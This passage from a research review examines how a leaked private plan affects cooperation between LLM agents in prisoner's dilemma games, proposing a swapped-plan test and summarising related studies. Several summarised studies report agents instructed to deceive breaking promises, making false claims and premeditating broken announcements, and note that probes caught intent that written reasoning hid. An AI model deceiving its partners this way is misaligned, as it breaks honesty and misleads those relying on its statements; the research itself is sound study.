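Zeroing does not separate such explanations cleanly. A token whose key is all zeros still receives attention, because its score of 0 becomes exp(0) = 1 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Zeroing also produces a cache that would never occur in normal use. Replacing one private text with another avoids this problem.

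### A proposed test with fixed words and swapped plans

Bai and Eisner did not run the following test, which is a proposal for the prisoner's dilemma. It keeps everything Alice says the same and changes only her private text.

1. Record a set of baseline games in which Alice has no order to cooperate or defect, and fix the words of each conversation.
2. Encode Alice's words again after each of the private texts below, with her basic system prompt and the public conversation in view each time.
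3. Give these encodings to Bob's model, along with his usual system prompt and plan, and record his choice.
4. In a separate copy of the same game, ask Bob to forecast Alice's choice, so that neither answer can influence the other.

| Text behind Alice's words | Content |
|---|---|
| Her own plan | The plan she wrote in that game |
| An opposite plan | A plan from another game that reaches the opposite decision |
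| A neutral plan | Notes on how to open the conversation, with no mention of either choice |
| Unrelated text that mentions defection | A story about two strangers, one of whom defects |

Each game also needs a baseline run, which provides a simple check on the software. Re-encoding Alice's words after Bob's own system prompt and plan should reproduce the baseline.

The four texts should have the same length, so that Alice's words keep their position. The opposite plan serves as a mismatched control. Researchers could create it by pairing each game in which Alice decided to cooperate with one in which she decided to defect, then swapping the plans. The same set of plans would then appear in both conditions, as in the audit by Cheng and colleagues. Random swaps would work less well because, with only two possible decisions, many swapped plans would contain the same decision as the originals.

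The paired plans should discuss defection about equally but differ in what Alice decides. Her words should be plausible under both plans. An honest or a deceptive Alice could say "Let's both cooperate," but an open threat to defect would contradict a cooperative plan and might produce unusual encodings.

If D is Bob's defection rate, the effect of the ordinary leak splits into two parts:

D_own − D_baseline = (D_neutral − D_baseline) + (D_own − D_neutral).

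The first bracket measures the effect of reusing encodings made in Alice's context, whatever she plans. The second measures what her actual plan adds.

### What each explanation predicts

In the format disturbance explanation, Bob's model behaves differently because the encodings are unfamiliar, regardless of what private text they encode. The priming and strategy inference explanations both depend on the content of that text, but in different ways.

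| Comparison | Format disturbance | Priming | Strategy inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral plan against baseline | Choice changes, and forecast may change | No difference in either | No difference in either |
| Defecting plan against cooperating plan | No difference in either | Little difference in either if both discuss defection equally | Forecast follows Alice's decision, and choice may follow the forecast |
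| Unrelated text about defection against neutral plan | No difference in either | More defection, and perhaps more forecasts of defection | No difference in either |

Bob's choice alone cannot show that he inferred Alice's strategy, because he may defect whatever he expects her to do. Showing this requires that his forecasts follow her plan and that his choices change with those forecasts.

Priming might still affect the forecast. A plan that ends with a decision to defect could make "defect" a more likely answer to any question, even if both plans mention defection equally often. Two versions of the unrelated story would help, one ending in defection and one in cooperation. With F as the rate at which Bob forecasts defection, the useful quantity is

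(F_defecting plan − F_cooperating plan) − (F_defecting story − F_cooperating story).

If this difference is clearly above zero, a decision in Alice's plan affects Bob's view of her more than the same decision by a stranger does. If it is near zero, priming could explain the forecasts.

Private content and side effects of the cache may both affect cooperation. In Ong (2026), *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, models played a prisoner's dilemma after seeing pictures unrelated to the game. Pixtral-12B defected in 74 of 200 rounds with no picture, about 126 with pictures of kindness and about 147 with pictures of selfishness. Both the presence of a picture and its subject therefore affected how often Pixtral-12B defected. For LLaMA-3.2, the subject made no measurable difference.

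Written reasoning may weaken priming. When Ong told Pixtral-12B and Qwen 2.5 VL to reason before choosing, their choices after kind and selfish pictures no longer differed significantly, although both models defected more overall. Bob already writes a reflection before he decides, so researchers should run the proposed test with and without that reflection.

The unrelated story must not contain a message about how to behave. *The Power of Stories* (Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) found that agents running on Llama 3.1 70B contributed more to a shared pool when given stories about teamwork than when given nonsense stories. But the prompt told each agent that the story influenced its behaviour, so the agents may have been following an instruction.

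Researchers should also test separately whether Bob confuses himself with Alice. If he mistook her decision for his own, he might defect more when her plan was to defect, even if his forecast stayed the same. Researchers could repeat Bob's own instructions after the conversation, as Chen and colleagues did for their agents. If this removed the effect on his choices but not any effect on his forecasts, confusion would be the likelier explanation.

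If Bob's forecasts did not change at all, his model might be unable to recover private facts from Alice's utterances. Researchers could test this with a version of the private-fact task in which they put one of four made-up code words in Alice's private text, keep her utterances the same and ask Bob's model which word it was. A score well above chance, which is 25 per cent, would show that the model can recover such facts. That would make this explanation less likely if the model still failed to forecast Alice's choice.

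The test would also need more games than the original experiment. If Bob cooperates about 65 per cent of the time, we would need roughly 1,400 independent games for each private text to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference in his cooperation rate. Using the same conversation for both texts should reduce that number, because the two versions of each game would differ less by chance.

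## Games in which a strategy is shown openly or learned over repeated rounds

Bob cooperated less when traces of Alice's private text reached him, but knowing a partner's intentions does not have to reduce cooperation. The effect depends on whether the partner expects those intentions to be discovered, whether they are final, and whether they are conditional on what the other player does. Researchers have studied these questions with players who read text or code, or who learn from past moves. None of them passed a cache from one agent to another, so none repeated Bai and Eisner's experiment.

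### Players who expect their intentions to show

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) study translucent players, who believe that if they change strategy, others may notice and respond. Game theorists usually assume that the others would carry on as before.

Halpern and Pass open with an example in which two firms each decide whether to cooperate or sue. A firm earns a small reward r by suing and loses a larger amount p if it is sued. Each firm discusses its decision privately with its board but believes that the decision leaks with probability ε. Suppose a firm expects its rival to sue if the rival learns of a planned lawsuit, and to cooperate otherwise. The firm then gets 0 by cooperating and r − εp on average by suing, so it should cooperate if εp > r. They remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

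The same reasoning works with Alice and Bob's payoffs. Suppose Bob detects a planned defection with probability ε, defects when he detects one, and otherwise cooperates. Alice gets 3 points by cooperating. If she defects, she averages

5(1 − ε) + ε = 5 − 4ε.

She does better by cooperating when 3 > 5 − 4ε, or ε > 1/2. In a repeated game where players retaliate permanently against defection, the same threshold applies to the chance of another round, because the risk of detection here deters defection just as later punishment would.

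*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) considers a player who believes that the partner will detect a planned defection with probability α, and will otherwise cooperate with probability β. In its version of the game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b. Cooperating earns βb − c on average and defecting earns (1 − α)βb, so cooperation is rational if αβb > c.

Alice and Bob's payoffs need a slightly different formula, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Cooperating is better for Alice if

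3β > α + (1 − α)(1 + 4β),  or  α > (1 + β) / 4β.

Bob cooperated in 78 per cent of baseline games when Alice had no special instruction. With β at 78 per cent, Alice would have to expect detection more than 57 per cent of the time for cooperation to be worthwhile. If β were below one third, cooperation would not be worthwhile even if detection were certain.

Neither calculation accounts for false alarms, in which Bob defects even though Alice meant to cooperate. False alarms lower the reward for honesty and help explain why Alice still gained by defecting even when her plan was leaked.

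Capraro and Halpern stress that a player's choice depends on what she believes about detection, not on what her partner actually does. Bai and Eisner promised Alice in the prompt that Bob would not see her plan, so she had no reason to fear detection. A secret leak cannot deter Alice from planning to defect, although it can lead Bob to punish her for the plan. Testing Capraro and Halpern's theory would require telling Alice about the leak and leaving her free to choose.

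Capraro and Halpern use the theory to explain why people cooperate in anonymous laboratory games, where players cannot see guilt on each other's faces. They suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, and they cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies.

Translucency also weakens the dominance argument for defection, which assumes that the other player's choice stays fixed. If Bob's choice may change with Alice's, Halpern and Pass rule out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of an alternative. Cooperating can earn Alice 3 points and defecting can earn her as little as 1, so this test does not rule out cooperation. It does not rule out defection either, so the theory allows cooperation but does not predict it.

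Halpern and Pass also point out that modelling a leak is difficult if players can revise their choices afterwards, because it is then unclear what it means for a player to "intend" an action. Alice's plan raises this difficulty, since she writes it before the conversation and can change her mind later.

### Learning the other player's move before choosing

In Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), participants played a series of single games, each against a different opponent. *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* reports that membership of a "bonus group" let them learn the opponent's final decision in some games. Many people competed when they knew the opponent's decision, whether the opponent had competed or cooperated, but cooperated when they did not know it. According to *Eristic reasoning*, 37 per cent cooperated when they lacked this information.

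The pattern is hard to explain as a response to the opponent's likely move. Suppose someone cooperates at rate r₁ after learning of cooperation and at rate r₂ after learning of defection. If that person thinks the opponent will cooperate with probability π, the rate without information should be

π r₁ + (1 − π) r₂,

which lies between r₁ and r₂. The observed rate was higher than both. One explanation is that people who don't know the move fail to think through each possibility, and so miss that defection is better in both cases. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* also describes a rival theory, in which uncertain players attend less to differences in their own payoffs and more to differences in their opponents'.

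If Bob behaved like these participants, greater certainty about Alice could make him defect whatever she intended. This would explain why he cooperated less under all three versions of her prompt. His forecasts fit this explanation less well, because the leak made him predict cooperation less often when Alice was instructed to cooperate, so he does not seem to have become surer of her. The participants were also told plainly what the other player's actual, final move was, whereas Bob received only a trace of Alice's instructions and plan.

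Riemer and colleagues gave language models similar information in repeated games. In one condition, the prompt told Llama 3 70B what its partner would actually do next. The partner always made the same move, so defection was the best choice in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. The model still earned 0.84 points per round less than the best possible play, which means it often cooperated. A simple learning program that started with no knowledge of the payoffs or the partner fell short of the best possible play by only 0.09 points per round.

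The model's difficulty seems to have been in using the information. When the prompt gave the true next move and stressed maximising reward, the loss was 0.77 points. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers removed the record of past rounds, and to 0.24 when they removed the payoffs instead. The loss was also lower, at 0.55, with one prompt that gave the model's own forecast in place of the true move. Revealing a partner's move therefore does not reliably make a model defect, even when defection is best.

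Predicting the next move is also not enough when the partner reacts, because the model must consider how its present choice will affect later moves. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 predicted 88.9 per cent of the moves of a partner that used tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move. Yet it scored 4.79 points per round below the best possible play, compared with 0.25 below for the learning program.

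People also struggle to respond well to a strategy they know. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer and truthfully told them that it would respond to any defection by defecting in every later round. The best reply depends on how likely the game is to continue. Only 1 to 3 per cent of participants played exactly as the theory predicts, and 3 to 8 per cent did so at least 95 per cent of the time.

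### Programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, players submit programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A program could follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". If Alice and Bob both submit it, they get 3 points each. If Bob switches to a different program, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1 point. Neither player gains by switching alone, so cooperation is an equilibrium even if the game is played only once.

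This works because the program runs as written and its owner cannot change it after the other player's program has read it. A plan lacks this guarantee, since Alice could write that she will cooperate if Bob does, and then defect.

She obeyed her hidden orders in at least 98 per cent of games, which made them more reliable than a plan. But the orders did not depend on Bob's behaviour, so knowing them gave him no reason to cooperate. An open commitment to cooperate gives the other player a reason to cooperate only if that player would lose the promised cooperation by defecting.

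Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs that Alice and Bob face. They compared three types of agent:

- payoff maximisers, with no other instruction
- cooperative maximisers, with instructions not to deceive or exploit
- deceptive maximisers, with instructions to mislead where this helped

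Each of the 10 runs had 10 stages, and the programs played 10 rounds in each stage. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one and the record of play. While running, the new program could also read the opponent's current code. Each agent first described its planned strategy in ordinary language, but its opponent never saw that description.

All three types of agent generally earned most when they faced a cooperative maximiser. The other two types exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. Programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage. Later programs were simpler and relied more on the history of play, and many used variants of tit-for-tat.

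Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the types that earned more became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative maximisers and a population of deceptive maximisers were both stable, so open code did not guarantee that the cooperative type would prevail. The experiment had no matching condition with hidden code, so it does not measure how much openness changed cooperation.

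Language models can often predict what a strategic program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 84.2 per cent of the programs, even after software had replaced their names and variables with meaningless strings. The code in this test was complete and readable, unlike the trace of a plan in Alice's encodings.

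### Recognising a strategy from past moves

Players in repeated games can also learn a strategy without seeing a plan or program. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied this with a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which played 30 rounds against one of five fixed strategies. The model saw the payoffs, up to ten recent rounds and a stated 70 per cent chance of another round. Its prompt did not name the opponent's strategy.

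The researchers stopped the model's written reasoning after each sentence and measured the probabilities the model gave to each possible opponent and each choice. They ran 50 games against each strategy. "Best choice" in the table means the choice that earns the model the most over time.

| Opponent's strategy | Identified before reasoning | Identified after reasoning | Probability of best choice before | Probability of best choice after |
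|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.7% | 87.8% | 27.1% | 83.3% |
| Always defect | 90.6% | 96.0% | 34.2% | 93.6% |
| Choose at random | 0.0% | 26.1% | 32.0% | 86.8% |
| Retaliate permanently | 9.7% | 20.7% | 40.7% | 87.9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49.3% | 51.4% | 71.3% | 35.2% |

Defecting was the best choice against a player that always cooperated, because that player never retaliated. The model gave the opponent's actual strategy an average probability of 0.65 in the first ten rounds and 1.0 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.98. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Within a round, the model's belief about this opponent settled at a median of 40 per cent of the way through its reasoning, and its choice at a median of 98 per cent.

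Tit-for-tat produced the opposite problem. Cooperation was the best choice, but the model became less likely to recognise the strategy as the game went on. The average probability it gave the correct answer fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Once both players had defected repeatedly, the recent history made tit-for-tat look like constant defection. The model then defected again, which added to the misleading evidence.

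In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds in which the model misidentified the strategy, it had reached the correct answer earlier in the same reasoning. Some mistakes were unavoidable, because different strategies can produce the same ten moves. For example, a player that retaliates permanently looks like an unconditional cooperator until someone defects.

Accurate knowledge of a partner's strategy can therefore raise or lower cooperation. Recognising an unconditional cooperator gave the model a reason to defect, while recognising tit-for-tat would have given it a reason to cooperate. All five strategies stayed fixed, so the study cannot show how a model would respond to a partner that changes strategy. Unlike the model in this study, Bob had no past moves to learn from in the leaked-plan game.

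### Open and silent games

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, the same three researchers (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested whether messages help when partners can compare them with later behaviour. Pairs of agents running on Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In open games, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing, and its partner read it before the next round. In silent games, agents sent no messages. In both versions, software added noise by reversing an agent's choice 10 per cent of the time, so a partner could not tell a mistake from a deliberate defection.

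Each agent had neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions that its partner could not see. Each pairing played 15 games in each version. Messages were not binding, and deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1 per cent for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones.

Honest messages helped agents recover from defection. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.09 in silent games and 0.22 in open ones. In one silent game, two neutral agents retaliated out of step and eventually both defected in every round. In an open game, one agent announced a defection but said it hoped to cooperate later, and both players returned to cooperation soon afterwards.

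Even the benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 28 per cent of rounds without communication and 33 per cent of rounds with it. Deceptive agents mostly defected in both cases.

The effect also depended on whether players could withhold cooperation from a liar. In one four-player game, everyone benefited when any player cleaned a shared resource, so the others could not exclude a liar from the benefits. A deceptive agent playing with three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with them. It falsely claimed to be cleaning in 43.1 per cent of the rounds in which it took from the resource.

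Each agent also wrote down a strategy before the first round, but neither it nor its partner saw that text afterwards. Comparing the open and silent games therefore measures the effect of messages, not of access to a partner's plan. Unlike these agents, Alice could see her plan throughout the conversation.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for deceptive intent inside the model. They took rounds in which a deceptive agent had promised to cooperate, and trained a probe on its internal state just before it stated its choice. The probe separated intended defection from intended cooperation perfectly, while a classifier given the agent's private reasoning did no better than chance. However, the agent intended to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 rounds, and the state just before an answer probably contains that answer. The result does not show that a partner could find the same information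 in the encodings of an earlier message.

### What a private plan adds to a public announcement

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six different games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then made its choice, which did not have to match the announcement. The researchers recorded all three separately. The agents saw everyone's announcements and the results of earlier rounds, but not each other's plans.

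The researchers classed a broken announcement as premeditated if the private plan had already named a different action from the one announced. In groups whose agents all ran on the same model, about 79 per cent of broken announcements were premeditated, a figure that combines the published rates for three models in six games. The share ranged from 4.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma to over 99 per cent for the same model in the Diner's Dilemma.

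The published categories also make it possible to calculate how often each agent's announcement and plan matched its final choice. The table covers the three games with only two actions:

- In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill and choose a cheap or an expensive dish.
- In El Farol Bar, going out is worthwhile only if fewer than half the players go.
- In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses unless someone volunteers.

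| Game | Model | Announcement matched choice | Plan matched choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3% | 99.5% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 1.6% | 99.4% |
| El Farol Bar | GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 61.5% |
| El Farol Bar | Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4% | 68.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4% | 100.0% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 53.7% |
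| Volunteer's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.1% | 64.4% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 34.3% | 90.5% |

The plan predicted the agent's choice better than the announcement did in eight of the nine cases. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, GPT-5.2 often departed from its plan after the announcements, and its own announcement was the better predictor. A partner who had read that plan could have confidently expected the wrong choice.

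The Diner's Dilemma is the closest of the six games to the prisoner's dilemma. The expensive dish always earns a player more, but everyone does better if all choose the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents usually broke their announcements by choosing the expensive dish. Llama agents instead announced the expensive dish and then chose the cheap one, earning close to the full cooperative payoff. A partner who saw the Llama agents' plans would have found more cooperation than their announcements suggested.

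Honesty did not always lead to cooperation either. When Claude and GPT agents played the Diner's Dilemma together, most at first announced the cheap dish but chose the expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. The agents had learned to predict each other, but they kept defecting and still earned 2 points per round.

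More information could also hurt an agent that believed false announcements. A single Llama agent playing with four GPT agents earned 0.82 points per round when it announced first, but only 0.23 when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments while GPT did not. However, when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned more than their partners.

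Even a private plan may leave out part of what shapes a choice. Shi and colleagues warn that the written text may not reflect the model's underlying computation. Das and Dube studied reasoning traces with a technique that estimates which words a model's internal state is close to producing. Words about exploitation appeared in those estimates but not in the written reasoning in 73.9 per cent of rounds, and words about punishment did so in 70.6 per cent.

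### What each partner could see

The experiments differ from the cache leak in what they revealed and in how far the other player could rely on it.

| Study | What the player could see | Was it true? | Was it binding? | Repeated play? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | The opponent's move, in some games | Yes | Yes, the move was final | No |
| Riemer and colleagues | The partner's next move | Yes | Yes, for that round | Yes |
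| Duffy and colleagues | The computer's full strategy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | The opponent's program | Yes, though code could be misleading | Yes, for each ten-round game | Yes |
| Das and Dube | Past moves | Yes | No promise, but the strategy was fixed | Yes |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | Past moves and messages | Messages could be false | No | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Announcements and past results | Announcements were often false | No | Yes |
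| Bai and Eisner | Alice's words, with a trace of her private text | The orders were accurate, but the plan could change | Alice nearly always obeyed orders, but a plan did not bind her | No |

None of the repeated-game studies in the table let one language-model agent read another's private plan or system prompt. In *Experiment That Predicted How AI Agents Would Cooperate*, a developer who posts as erenkaratas describes an informal test that may have come closer. Two AI agents played an iterated prisoner's dilemma with no, partial or full visibility of each other. The developer reports that partial visibility produced more cooperation than full visibility, and that with complete information the cooperative agent found reasons to abandon its strategy. The short comment gives no numbers, does not name the models and does not explain what "full" visibility included. The result may be worth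 testing in a controlled experiment, but it is not evidence that seeing a partner's plan reduces cooperation.
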